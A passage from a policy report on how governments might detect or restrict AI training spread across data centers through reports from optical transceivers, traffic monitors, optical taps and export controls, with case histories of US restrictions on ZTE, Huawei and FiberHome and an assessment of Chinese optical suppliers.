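Cignal AI objects that transceivers have no outside management connection. It also points out that they can't store or analyze the data passing through them, and that large cloud companies often encrypt that data with MACsec, a standard for protecting Ethernet links.

Most modules do communicate only through their host, and Homma and colleagues' proposal also sends every request through it. But some, such as the 800-gigabit modules in Nokia's *Infinite Capacity Engine*, can be managed over the fiber link itself and stream readings continuously. Nokia sells these features as an advantage over conventional modules, so a regulator couldn't assume that other makers' products have them.

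But a signed statement doesn't need its own connection, because the host can't change it undetected while passing it on. The operator could still block the statement, but the registry would notice that it was missing, and the law could require the operator to explain why.

Encryption is less of an obstacle, because the scheme does not involve reading the traffic. MACsec hides the contents of a link but not the number of wavelengths or their data rate. Encryption may even help, because a module that encrypts traffic has to handle secret keys, which is part of what signing requires. OIF has started work on a profile for MACsec in 1.6-terabit pluggable modules.

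Large operators often run their own controllers, so a maker may receive no data after a sale. FreeBSD (2026), an open-source operating system, includes code from Netflix for reading module registers, so an operator can read them without the maker's software. Nokia sells a program that manages its intelligent pluggables in any host, but a cloud company does not have to use it. The duty to submit reports would therefore have to fall on the operator, and the maker would have to build in the signing function and vouch for the keys.

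A 2023 US executive order is a partial precedent for such a duty. As Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it required reports on computing clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that it showed such reporting to be workable, but adds that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company tried to mislead.

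### A prototype inside one cluster

The closest experiment measured traffic between servers, not between data centers. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test on two rented servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. A small program on each server recorded how much data passed between them. In one comparison, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second, roughly 100,000 times the inference average of about 10 kilobytes per second. Inference traffic was lower because copies of a model that answer users' requests have no gradients to exchange.

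Sarbakysh and Moskvin set an alarm at 1 megabyte per second. During permitted work, generating images came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded it, so a real scheme would have to exempt loading. They also tried DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm.

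Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the results count as evidence only if the operator's attestation establishes that the monitor covers every link between the nodes and that nobody has altered the readings. The prototype guarantees neither. It monitors only the main network connections, and its software runs on machines that the operator controls, so they call it "trivially spoofable". They suggest secure hardware as a remedy. They leave open whether the method would detect reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model.

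Both conditions apply equally to links between sites. Signatures from inside the modules would help detect altered readings. Covering every link is harder, because someone has to account for all the fiber leaving a building, including fiber owned by telecom companies.

The 100,000-fold difference is less useful between sites because two data centers may send each other backups, copies of models and customers' files all day, whereas groups of servers reserved for inference have little reason to exchange data. One 800-gigabit wavelength can also carry 100,000 times as much traffic as the alarm level, so a report that a wavelength is switched on would not show whether traffic had passed such a limit.

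### Limits between groups of chips, and taps on the fiber

The prototype tests an idea for preventing training as well as detecting it. Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that chips could come in a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast connections to one another but that owners could not easily network with other chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted this to chips already in use. Special networking equipment would allow fast communication within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only about 1 megabit per second in or out. Inspections and security cameras would confirm that nobody had changed the wiring.

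They derive the limit from Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each group has to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds:

810 gigabytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

For inference, a group of the same size takes in at most about 85 kilobytes of text per second, 1.5 million times less than training requires. Scher and Thiergart suppose that better methods make exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, so that training needs only 13.1 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would still slow such a run about 100-fold, while leaving enough bandwidth for inference. Loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow occasional fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours.

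This would be too strict for a site cap, because it would also prevent the training that the cap allows within one facility. A regulator could instead set a limit at the edge of the site, but that limit would affect backups and all other traffic between sites.

Optical taps would give a regulator much more information. A tap splits the light in a fiber and sends part of it to a second receiver. The splitter contains no electronics, so two governments that distrust each other's chips can each study a copy of the signal on their own computers. Instead of keeping all the traffic, each can record a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and later ask the operator to show in a secure room what computation produced a particular piece of traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes with physical taps.

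On long-distance links, taps would be expensive. The fiber carries a coherent signal, so each party would need a coherent receiver for every wavelength in each direction, which comes to 340 receivers for WhiteFiber's link. At full capacity, that link would carry about 1.5 million terabytes a day in each direction, far too much to store. The operator would also have to supply encryption keys or prove in some other way what the encrypted data contained.

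| Method | Where it operates | What it measures | Access it requires | What it shows about training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits between groups of chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Inside the site | Amount of data entering and leaving each group | Inspections and cameras near the chips | Makes large runs that need fast exchange impractical |
| Optical taps | On the fiber | The traffic or its hashes | Equipment at the site and the operator's help with checks | Can test what a computation was for |
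| Reports from optical equipment | In modules and line systems | Which sites are linked, and at what capacity | The makers' cooperation and occasional inspections | Shows only that joint training is possible |

For a domestic site cap, reports from the equipment would probably be enough for the regulator to identify the links that need explaining. It could then ask for records of what the chips at the connected sites were doing. Taps make more sense for a treaty between rivals, where neither side would accept the other's records.

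### Secrecy and distrust

A list of the largest links between AI sites would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Homma and colleagues warn that detailed diagnostic data can reveal how a network is designed, and changes in polarization can also show disturbances along the cable. A site cap doesn't require that information, so the statements should leave it out. The regulator could also hold only the total capacity between each pair of sites and have the operator keep the module-level records for inspectors. The regulator would then be less able to spot errors, but a break-in would expose less information.

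Reporting should also be one-way. Homma and colleagues prohibit outside controllers from writing to the registers used for firmware updates, because an attacker could use them to install malware that stays in the module. Letting a regulator switch off links remotely would give attackers a similar target.

Foreign customers would have another reason to object if American modules reported to the US government. They would have much the same worry that American officials have about Huawei equipment, and some would choose Chinese-made equipment that did not report. Ansari lists such concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. Sending the reports to an international body might help, but the parties would still need to trust the chips that signed them.

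Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves signs an inspector can find, but need not be tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. By that standard, an optical module would not have to withstand every attack by a government laboratory. A broken seal, a missing statement or an unfamiliar firmware measurement would be enough to prompt a visit. This standard is reasonable for a domestic rule, since a company caught cheating can face fines or lose its permit, but a state that could leave a treaty without penalty would have less to fear from discovery.

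### Adding reports to equipment already in use

Makers could add some reporting to existing modules through new firmware, which can add features to a module without an update to its host (OIF 2025). But firmware can't add protected storage for a private key if the hardware has none, and a key in ordinary memory is easier to copy. The hundreds of thousands of 400-gigabit modules already in use would therefore give weaker evidence, and a regulator would have to rely more on inspecting them.

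New modules could be built with the protection. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in metering for AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Optical modules might take less time, because they would only have to sign a few existing readings, not track every calculation. The signing key could also sit in a small separate chip, so makers would not have to redesign the DSP.

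Monitoring line systems could cover old and new modules together, because a monitor at an amplifier site can count every wavelength on the route, whatever module sent it. Operators also replace amplifiers less often than transceivers. Epoch AI's 4,800-kilometer network would have roughly 60 amplifier sites and 345,000 transceivers. The count would give only an estimate of capacity, because wavelengths differ in data rate. It would also miss links that run without amplifiers, which can be up to about 75 kilometers long, so inspectors would still have to check the modules on those links.

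## What past export controls on optical equipment achieved

The United States has restricted sales to all three main Chinese makers of coherent equipment: ZTE in 2016 and 2018, Huawei since 2019 and FiberHome since 2020. It acted over sanctions violations, national security and human rights rather than AI training, but the cases show what happens when American suppliers have to stop selling. The 2018 ban nearly ruined ZTE, but Huawei still led the world in sales of optical transport systems in 2025, after more than six years of restrictions.

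### What needs a license today

An American company can sell a coherent transceiver to most Chinese buyers without a license. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the *Commerce Control List*, which sorts goods and know-how into numbered entries, each with its own license requirements. The table gives the content of the four most relevant entries as of August 2026.

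| Entry | What it covers | Where a license is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5A001 | Telecom equipment with unusual features, such as hardening against nuclear radiation or the ability to intercept mobile calls | China and many other countries |
| 5A991 | Other telecom equipment, including laser equipment that uses coherent transmission, combines several wavelengths or amplifies light | A few countries, such as Iran and North Korea |
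| 5E001 | Know-how for making certain equipment, including laser equipment that combines wavelengths less than 100 gigahertz apart | Every country except Canada, unless an exception applies |
| 5E991 | Know-how for making equipment in 5A991 | The same few countries as 5A991 |

Coherent transceivers and the amplifiers in line systems fall under export control entry 5A991, which is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The control list treats parts specially designed for telecom equipment the same way as the equipment itself, so a coherent DSP would normally fall under 5A991 too. Encryption can move a product to a stricter entry, 5A002, which covers networking equipment that encrypts data with all but the weakest keys. This stricter entry could apply to modules with built-in MACsec, although a license exception covers many commercial encryption products.

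The controls on know-how are tighter than those on finished equipment. An American firm could ship finished modules to a Chinese cloud company but might need a license to send it the design files. However, the 100-gigahertz spacing limit is starting to look dated. An 800ZR signal, at 118.2 billion symbols a second, takes up more than 100 gigahertz of spectrum, so neighboring 800ZR wavelengths have to be farther apart than the limit. Read literally, the entry would not cover know-how for a device that worked only at that rate. But many coherent devices can also run at lower rates with closer spacing, so the entry probably still covers their designs.

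The same limit appears in the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls. Finland and Japan, the home countries of Nokia and NTT, are members, so they already have a basis for controlling this know-how. Wassenaar has no equivalent of 5A991. Every member, including Russia, would have to agree to add coherent equipment to the shared list, so the United States would probably have to act alone or with a smaller group.

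Recent US rules have not filled this gap. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* restricted chip exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but exempts American companies there that meet reporting requirements. The rule covers chips and remote access to them. *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026) describes FCC measures on optical transceivers, but these apply to the American market, not exports.

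### How the rules apply to a chip made in Taiwan

The law is much stricter for companies on the Entity List. Sellers may need a license to supply them with almost anything American, even goods that anyone else can buy freely. To see what the foreign direct product rule adds, suppose an American company designs a coherent DSP, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the chip ships directly to a buyer in China. An exporter would work through four steps.

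1. **Check whether ordinary US jurisdiction covers the chip.** According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, US rules cover goods in the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and foreign goods with too much controlled American content. For most destinations, the limit is 25% of the product's value. A chip made in Taiwan that never enters the United States may fall outside all of these categories, because the American contribution is mainly a design, not physical parts.

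2. **Check how the chip was designed and made.** Under the current rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foreign-made product can still be covered if it comes directly from listed American technology or software. The list, which the legal site PocketLaw reproduces, includes both 5E001 and 5E991, so an American DSP design should qualify. The chip can also qualify through the factory, if the plant or a major piece of its equipment is itself a product of American technology.

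3. **Check the buyer.** The rule applies only to companies with a special mark on the Entity List, known as footnote 1. In 2020, the companies with this mark were Huawei and its listed affiliates. The seller needs a license if it knows that one of them is a party to the sale, or that the chip will go into equipment one of them makes, buys or orders.

4. **Apply for a license if the chip and the buyer both meet the tests.** For Huawei, the bureau's starting point is to refuse. It judges an application case by case if the product can support only telecom equipment below the 5G level.

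Whether this chip requires a license depends heavily on the buyer. Huawei could not get it without one, but an ordinary Chinese cloud company could, because export classification 5A991 requires no license for China. FiberHome is on the Entity List but did not receive the footnote 1 mark in 2020, so an American firm would need a license to ship it the chip from California but might not need one to ship from Taiwan. ZTE has been off the Entity List since 2017.

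Another gap is that, for now, a subsidiary that is not itself on the Entity List can generally buy what its listed parent cannot. The United States extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies in September 2025 but suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027.

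### The Soviet Union and ZTE

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export bans through a committee, CoCom. It kept advanced fiber-optic systems out of the Soviet Union, partly because Western intelligence agencies had more trouble intercepting calls over fiber than calls by radio. In 1990, the US government stopped the telephone company US West from helping build a fiber line across the Soviet Union. CoCom eased its telecom limits after the Soviet Union broke up. A new fiber cable connected Russia with Denmark in 1993, and the members dissolved CoCom in 1994. The limits had lasted because the leading suppliers were in member countries and had little Soviet business to lose, whereas China now has large optical makers of its own.

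ZTE was the first of those makers to lose its American suppliers. In March 2016, the Commerce Department put ZTE and three affiliates on the Entity List, accusing the company of selling systems with American technology to Iran. Lightwave's *Optical component suppliers brace for ZTE export ban effects* (2016) shows how much the revenue at risk varied among suppliers. Andrew Schmitt, founder of Cignal AI, estimated that ZTE provided about 25% of the revenue of Acacia, then an independent company preparing to go public. Oclaro, another American component maker, expected ZTE to provide more than 10% of its revenue that quarter. ZTE's share was about 1% at NeoPhotonics and less at Lumentum.

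The interruption ended within weeks, when the department issued the first of a series of temporary licenses that let ZTE keep buying while the two sides negotiated. In March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accepted $1.19 billion in penalties, part of which the government suspended. The department took ZTE off the list. A seven-year ban on American supplies, also part of the deal, would take effect only if ZTE broke the agreement.

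ZTE had promised to discipline employees involved in illegal sales, and it told the US government that it had acted, or would act, against 39 people. Lightwave's *U.S. Commerce Dept. finds ZTE violated export disciplinary agreement* reports that ZTE issued the letters of reprimand only after the Commerce Department asked for proof in February 2018. By then, ZTE had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees concerned. On April 15, the department banned US exports to ZTE until March 2025. By the middle of the next trading day, Acacia's shares had fallen 36% and Oclaro's 13%.

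ZTE halted its main operations, and the ban "nearly brought the company to its knees", according to Lightwave's *U.S. Commerce Department adds Fiberhome to Entity List* (2020). The Chinese government appealed to the White House, and in June the Commerce Department agreed to readmit ZTE under strict conditions. The ban lasted about three months instead of seven years.

The ZTE ban is the clearest case of an American export control hurting an optical equipment maker, but it provides little evidence about coherent parts because it covered all American components and software, including those in ZTE's phones. Acacia's sales figures show how much it depended on ZTE, but not how long ZTE could have lasted if it had lost only its coherent transceivers.

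The ban also may not have stopped anyone from building a fiber link. In 2016, Schmitt expected Huawei and FiberHome to meet Chinese telecom operators' urgent needs if ZTE could not. He was less sure whether customers would turn to them for less urgent needs or wait for ZTE to return.

### Huawei and FiberHome

The United States put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on May 16, 2019. Lightwave's *Huawei faces U.S. tech ban* described Huawei as more self-sufficient than ZTE and better able to withstand the loss of American supplies. The first restrictions had large gaps. A temporary license, with extensions, let American companies support existing Huawei networks and phones until August 2020. Huawei could also keep ordering chips from foreign factories if those chips fell outside US jurisdiction.

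The US government closed the second gap in two stages. In May 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei for the first time. This mainly affected chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools. Huawei could still look for equivalent chips designed by other companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed that option in August by extending the rule to qualifying chips regardless of who designed them. It also added 38 affiliates, bringing the number of listed Huawei companies to 153. An industry association asked the bureau to exempt chips based on technology several generations old, and another commenter asked for licenses where foreign suppliers sold similar products. The bureau refused both requests,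 reasoning that the government needed to review every transaction and that foreign-made goods should face the same policy as American ones.

Huawei therefore had 15 months between its listing and the full foreign rule to buy foreign chips and plan replacements. The bureau had also given foreign factories a limited period to finish orders already in production in May 2020, but it rejected a request to extend that period to six months.

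The restrictions also hurt American companies. Huawei had been NeoPhotonics's main customer in China, and as many as a quarter of rural American carriers used Huawei equipment, according to comments the bureau received. Congress authorized $1 billion to help such carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Trade groups warned that an abrupt end to Huawei's support would leave networks and phones without security updates. When the bureau ended the temporary license, it kept a narrow exception for security research.

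How much the controls weakened Huawei's optical business is unclear. The company's first place in the 2025 ranking shows that the business survived, but China's large home market supports Huawei's sales, and the ranking does not measure the quality of its newest equipment. Huawei may also have used parts it bought before the rules tightened.

On May 22, 2020, the Commerce Department announced that it would list FiberHome and a subsidiary, accusing them of helping with surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The listing barred American suppliers from selling to FiberHome without a license, which the department rarely granted. NeoPhotonics said the decision would have no material effect on its near-term finances. That small financial effect may help explain why there was no rush to rescue FiberHome as there had been with ZTE, although the human rights accusation would also have made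 a quick settlement harder.

### The bandwidth limit that Nvidia designed around

The nearest precedent for controlling AI through bandwidth is the license requirement that the United States imposed in October 2022 on exports of advanced AI chips to China. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, explains that the rule covered only chips that could both exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles.

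The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connections and leaving the processing power alone. It did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis says they performed almost as well as the originals in AI work, and that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export of H800, A800* reports that Intel followed with a version of its Gaudi 2 chip.

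CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that these sales were legal. But US officials concluded that such chips could be nearly as useful for training AI models as the ones they had restricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the test that October. Under the new criteria, a data center chip needs a license if it scores 4,800 or more, however slow its connections are. It also needs one if it scores 1,600 or more and has enough processing power for its area, a condition meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same result.

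The document appears to contradict itself on connection speed. In reply to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was keeping this measure, but the new criteria later in the document include only processing power and density. In a summary, the bureau confirmed that it had removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a way of identifying restricted chips.

The 600-gigabyte limit applied to connections between chips, usually inside a server, so its failure doesn't prove that controls on long fiber links would fail, but it does show the danger of limiting only one feature of a product. If a rule covered only modules that carry at least 800 gigabits per second, a developer could buy twice as many 400-gigabit modules and get the same capacity at a higher cost. A limit on the total capacity between two sites would be harder to avoid, just as the density condition made it harder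 to replace large chips with many small ones.

The 2023 rule also makes it harder to extend existing chip controls to optics. A company had asked whether a chip for a switch or router might count as an AI chip if it was powerful enough. The bureau replied that it had not intended the controls for telecom equipment or parts designed for it. A coherent DSP does a great deal of arithmetic, but restricting it would require a new control-list entry or a change to 5A991.

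### Conditions for an effective control

The controls had the strongest effect on ZTE in 2018, when it depended on American parts, lost all of them at once and had no time to prepare. Huawei had more of its own technology, and its restrictions came in stages. When companies asked for more notice of the 2022 chip rule, the bureau said a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Coherent DSPs would be even easier to stockpile because the whole industry uses so few of them.

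The effect of the controls also depended on whether they covered foreign suppliers. The 2019 listing restricted American sellers but left foreign factories largely free to supply Huawei until the US issued two more rules. A new control on coherent equipment would leave the same gap for TSMC, Nokia and NTT unless the US applied the foreign direct product rule from the start or the other governments adopted matching controls.

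Sellers also have to be able to check whether the rule covers a sale. In 2020, component makers complained that they could not trace every chip through their customers' supply chains to find out whether it would end up with Huawei, even though a company's name is relatively simple to check. A control aimed at cross-site training would depend on a module's destination and use, which are much harder to check.

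Governments also have to keep a control in place after it starts causing economic harm. The ZTE ban was severe enough to make the company accept US terms, but the US and Chinese governments bargained over it and it ended early. The losses at Acacia and Oclaro gave American suppliers a reason to welcome the settlement.

None of these restrictions cut off all of China's large optical equipment makers at once. When the United States restricted ZTE, Huawei and FiberHome could still buy American parts. By the time it restricted Huawei and FiberHome, ZTE had regained access, so Chinese network operators have always had at least one large domestic supplier that could legally use American components. These cases show that the United States can damage an individual equipment maker, but they offer little evidence about whether it could stop a Chinese AI developer from connecting its sites.

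The real test would be a control on coherent equipment itself that covers all Chinese buyers, and the United States has not tried one. When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the 2022 chip rule, it looked for "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but China did not make. Complete coherent systems do not fit that description because Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome make them. Some of the parts inside might fit it, if those companies still have to buy them abroad.

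## What Chinese suppliers can make, and whom they can supply

Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome all offer coherent equipment that carries 800 gigabits per second on one wavelength, the speed American cloud companies now buy for links between AI sites. Huawei advertises up to 2 terabits per second. The origin of the parts inside is harder to establish. If Chinese makers still have to import some of them, controlling those parts could work even though controlling finished systems would not.

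### Equipment on offer in 2026

Huawei launched its fastest product at a trade fair in early 2026. It sends up to 2 terabits per second on a single wavelength over metropolitan distances, according to the company's own account in Developing Telecoms' *Huawei Launches Industry's First Single-Wavelength 2T Ultra-High-Speed Metro Solution* (2026). Huawei sells it across its main range of optical transport systems, and operators in Spain and Türkiye have tried it on live networks. The fastest generation that Cignal AI counted as deployed in April 2026 reached 1.6 terabits per second. If Huawei's product performs as advertised, it at least matches the best Western equipment in speed per wavelength.

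Huawei gives no distance for the 2-terabit rate. Converge Digest's *Huawei cites 1.6 Tbps single wavelength* reports older tests in which the company reached 1.77 terabits per second over 60 kilometers, 1.65 over 120 and 1.6 over 180. The links in Epoch AI's example of a 10-gigawatt training run average 209 kilometers, only slightly more than the longest distance tested.

For data center interconnect, Huawei sells a smaller chassis called the DC908 Pro, which is about 9 centimeters high. On its specification page, Huawei lists rates of up to 800 gigabits per wavelength and 12.8 terabits per chassis. Eleven chassis at each end would match the 136-terabit link that WhiteFiber runs in Georgia.

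ZTE is close behind. Shen (2026), in *Ultra-High-Speed Optical Transceivers and Core Components*, describes where the company stood in March 2026, when carriers were already deploying 400 gigabits per second on long-haul routes and 800 on metropolitan ones, and the next speed up for each was still in development. Lightwave's *ZTE* (2026) reports a faster trial in February 2025, in which ZTE and the carrier Türk Telekom sent 60 wavelengths of 1.6 terabits per second each over 170 kilometers of Istanbul's live network without regenerators. The total of 96 terabits per second on a fiber is nearly twice the capacity per fiber pair of the AI link that Ciena described to the ITU.

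Less information is available about FiberHome. Yicai's *烽火通信800G+空芯光纤完成实景验证* (September 2026) relayed the company's announcement that its 800-gigabit equipment for linking AI sites had passed an end-to-end test on hollow-core fiber. Light in this fiber travels through air instead of glass, which cuts the delay by about a third.

Chinese carriers already run large networks on domestic equipment. Huawei's *全系列400G/800G解决方案*, an undated brochure, describes a backbone with more than 190,000 kilometers of links that reaches 31 provincial regions and connects the eight regions where China is concentrating its data centers. Each line carries 80 wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second. Six wavelengths would be enough for the version of Epoch AI's training run in which sites exchange updates every 100 steps, so China would need no new long-distance equipment for low-communication training on that scale.

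ZTE (2026) also reports a trial of ordinary cross-site training, in which 1,024 GPUs in three AI data centers trained a 70-billion-parameter model over 600 kilometers of fiber, using 16 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second each. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's full gradient is about 1.1 terabits, which the 16 wavelengths could carry in less than a tenth of a second. ZTE found that delay over the distance had become a key factor in how efficiently the GPUs worked. The announcement contains no efficiency figures, and the cluster was tiny by the standards of leading developers, but the trial shows that a Chinese maker can supply the kind of link relevant to a site cap.

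### Which parts China makes and which it imports

Accelink, a state-controlled company in Wuhan, sells optical parts to Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome. As a listed company, it has to warn investors about its weaknesses. Its share prospectus, *2025年度向特定对象发行股票募集说明书* (2026), acknowledges that it mainly imports its high-speed optical and electronic chips from suppliers in the United States, Europe and other foreign countries, and lists changes to export controls among the events that could interrupt the supply. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, reports that Chinese firms make few of the advanced optoelectronic parts they need in some categories, but does not say which.

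Most of Accelink's revenue comes from products for data centers and local access networks, so its warning may not apply to the parts in a long-distance coherent system, which differ widely from one another.

**Coherent DSPs.** Huawei designs its own DSPs. Shen describes ZTE's lasers, modulators and receivers but does not identify who makes its DSPs, and FiberHome's source is also unclear. Chinese makers of pluggable modules have relied on Marvell. Hisense Broadband's 400-gigabit module used a Marvell DSP, according to Marvell (2022). Marvell's *Five Things to Know About the Future of Long Distance Optics* names Innolight and HG Genuine among the companies in a market to which Marvell supplies DSPs and other components.

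China has been trying to change this for years. According to Accelink's prospectus, the industry ministry made DSPs for optical transmission a priority in a development plan for 2021 to 2023, but Broadcom and Inphi, which Marvell bought, still held 90% of the market for DSPs in optical modules of all kinds.

Huawei designs its own DSPs, but since 2020 TSMC has needed an American license to make them. Huawei could have stockpiled older DSPs before the rule took effect, but a chip that supports 2 terabits per wavelength is unlikely to be that old. A Chinese factory probably makes it, although Huawei does not appear to have disclosed the factory or the process.

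**Lasers.** ZTE has designed a laser that can be tuned to 240 wavelengths. Its linewidth (the range of frequencies in its light) is 30 kilohertz, which Shen considers narrow enough for long-haul systems. A silicon filter selects the wavelength, but silicon emits light poorly, so this type of laser also needs a small chip of another semiconductor, usually indium phosphide. Shen doesn't say who makes that chip.

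Huawei once depended heavily on American suppliers for such parts. Lightwave's *Huawei faces U.S. technology access ban* (2019) reports an analyst's estimate that Huawei had provided 56% of revenue over the previous year at NeoPhotonics, an American maker of lasers and other coherent components. Huawei has kept selling new coherent systems since then, so it must have found other sources, whether in China, Japan or its own factories.

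Shi (2026), in *通信光互联行业：CW 激光器重构全球光芯片产业格局*, goes further and finds no generation gap between Chinese and foreign continuous-wave lasers. But these lasers feed silicon-based modules inside data centers, and those modules are less demanding than coherent ones. Shi was also writing for a brokerage that was recommending the sector to investors.

**Modulators and receivers.** ZTE pairs a silicon receiver with a modulator made from a thin film of lithium niobate, a crystal that responds quickly to electrical signals. Together they handle 128 billion symbols a second, slightly more than an 800ZR module sends, and need no indium phosphide. The main difficulty may be production. A strategy report from the Chinese Academy of Sciences acknowledges that China lags in fabricating chips that combine optics and electronics, lacks the core design software, and is weak in packaging and volume manufacturing.

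**Amplifiers and wavelength-selective switches.** China appears to depend least on foreign suppliers for these components. Accelink's *2025年年度报告* (2026) lists wavelength-selective switches and the two main types of amplifier among the company's products. Its transmission business, which includes them, earned 3.4 billion yuan (about $480 million) in 2025. Accelink buys the pump lasers that power its amplifiers from other companies, and its filings don't give the lasers' origin.

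| Part | Chinese supply | Possible dependence on imports | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent DSPs | Huawei's own designs | Marvell chips in other firms' pluggable modules; ZTE and FiberHome unclear | Small for Huawei's systems, large for pluggables |
| Tunable lasers | ZTE's own design | The light-emitting chip inside | Uncertain |
| Modulators and receivers | ZTE's lithium niobate and silicon parts | Design software and some high-speed chips | Small in speed, larger in volume production |
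| Amplifiers and wavelength-selective switches | Accelink's full range | Pump lasers | Small |

A sudden ban on parts would take time to have an effect. Accelink held 5.7 billion yuan of inventory at the end of 2025, up 45% in a year and equal to about seven months of its production costs. The company attributes the increase to customer demand, but the inventory would also help it through a ban.

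### What an older chip process costs

A newer chip process makes transistors smaller, so more fit on a chip and each uses less energy when it switches. A coherent DSP performs many calculations on every symbol, so its power use depends on the energy per calculation multiplied by the number of symbols per second. A designer limited to an older process can accept more heat, send fewer symbols per second, or simplify the filtering and error correction, which shortens the distance the signal can travel.

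As one indication of the difference, Accelink's prospectus reports that a 3-nanometer DSP from Acacia, made for short-reach modules, uses over 20% less power than existing designs. If moving from 7 nanometers to 5 and from 5 to 3 each saves 20% to 30%, a 7-nanometer chip uses about 1.6 to 2 times as much power as a 3-nanometer one for the same work.

The penalty is most serious in pluggable modules, because their small cases can shed only limited heat. A maker can avoid the problem by using a larger case or a chassis. ZTE's coherent transceivers use CFP2, a larger format than those common in links between data centers.

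Chinese factories can already make chips at around 7 nanometers, as the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone showed in 2023. That is enough for much coherent equipment. Marvell's *Coherent Optical DSPs* describes a 7-nanometer chip sold for 400-gigabit pluggables, and Ciena and Infinera both used 7-nanometer DSPs to reach 800 gigabits in chassis equipment around 2020. A Chinese designer with access to a domestic factory should be able to produce similar chips.

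Slower wavelengths also take up less of a fiber's spectrum, so more of them fit. *Evolution and Challenges of Algorithms and Chip in Longhaul Optical Transmission Systems* (Li, Zhou and Xin, 2025) points out that moving to 1.6 or 3.2 terabits per wavelength leaves the total capacity of a long-haul fiber roughly constant, because the faster signals have to be farther apart in frequency. The paper recommends using several fibers in parallel instead, since modern cables contain hundreds or thousands of them.

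Epoch AI's run shows how much this would cost. Suppose a Chinese developer had to build the fastest version of the network with 400-gigabit wavelengths, at the 32 terabits per fiber pair of Huawei's backbone:

6,000 terabits per second ÷ 32 ≈ 188 fiber pairs, instead of 118

690,000 transceivers × 25 watts ≈ 17 megawatts

At 25 watts each, which is a generous allowance, the 400-gigabit modules would use less than 0.2% of the run's 10 gigawatts. If each module cost $5,000, the same as an 800-gigabit one, the transceivers would cost about $3.5 billion. The extra fibers would also need amplifiers, which would raise the total cost of amplifiers from about $1.7 billion to $2.7 billion. The equipment would then cost about $6.2 billion instead of $3.4 billion. The difference is a little over 1% of the $240 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the data centers and servers.

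Chip production would not be much of an obstacle either. At 100 working DSPs per wafer, 690,000 transceivers would require 6,900 wafers. The 3.7 million GPUs in the same run would need more than 60,000 wafers, assuming about 60 large processors per wafer and no defects. A country that could make enough AI chips for such a run could therefore also make enough DSPs to connect them.

### Whether the Western lead will last

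The strongest argument that the Western lead will last concerns pluggable modules, a fast-growing market that Western firms dominate. An advanced chip process is especially valuable in these modules because of the limit on heat. Marvell has announced a 2-nanometer DSP, whereas Chinese chipmakers can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced processes. ZTE's white paper *单波 400G 长距光传输技术白皮书* dates the arrival of 800 gigabits on long-haul routes to 2028. Marvell already rates a pluggable module for 1,000 kilometers at that speed, although long-haul routes can be several times longer.

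Demand also favors the Western firms. Dell'Oro Group estimates that North America accounted for more than 40% of world spending on optical transport equipment in the second quarter of 2026. American cloud companies are in effect paying for the next generation of Western DSPs, and Huawei cannot sell to them.

The best counterargument rests on the technology's limits. Li and colleagues calculate that sending 1.6 terabits or more on one wavelength over long-haul distances, in the simple format used on such routes, would take more than 500 billion symbols a second. They consider further increases in the symbol rate unsustainable. If they are right, Western makers will also have to use more wavelengths and fibers in parallel, and a newer chip process will give them less of an advantage.

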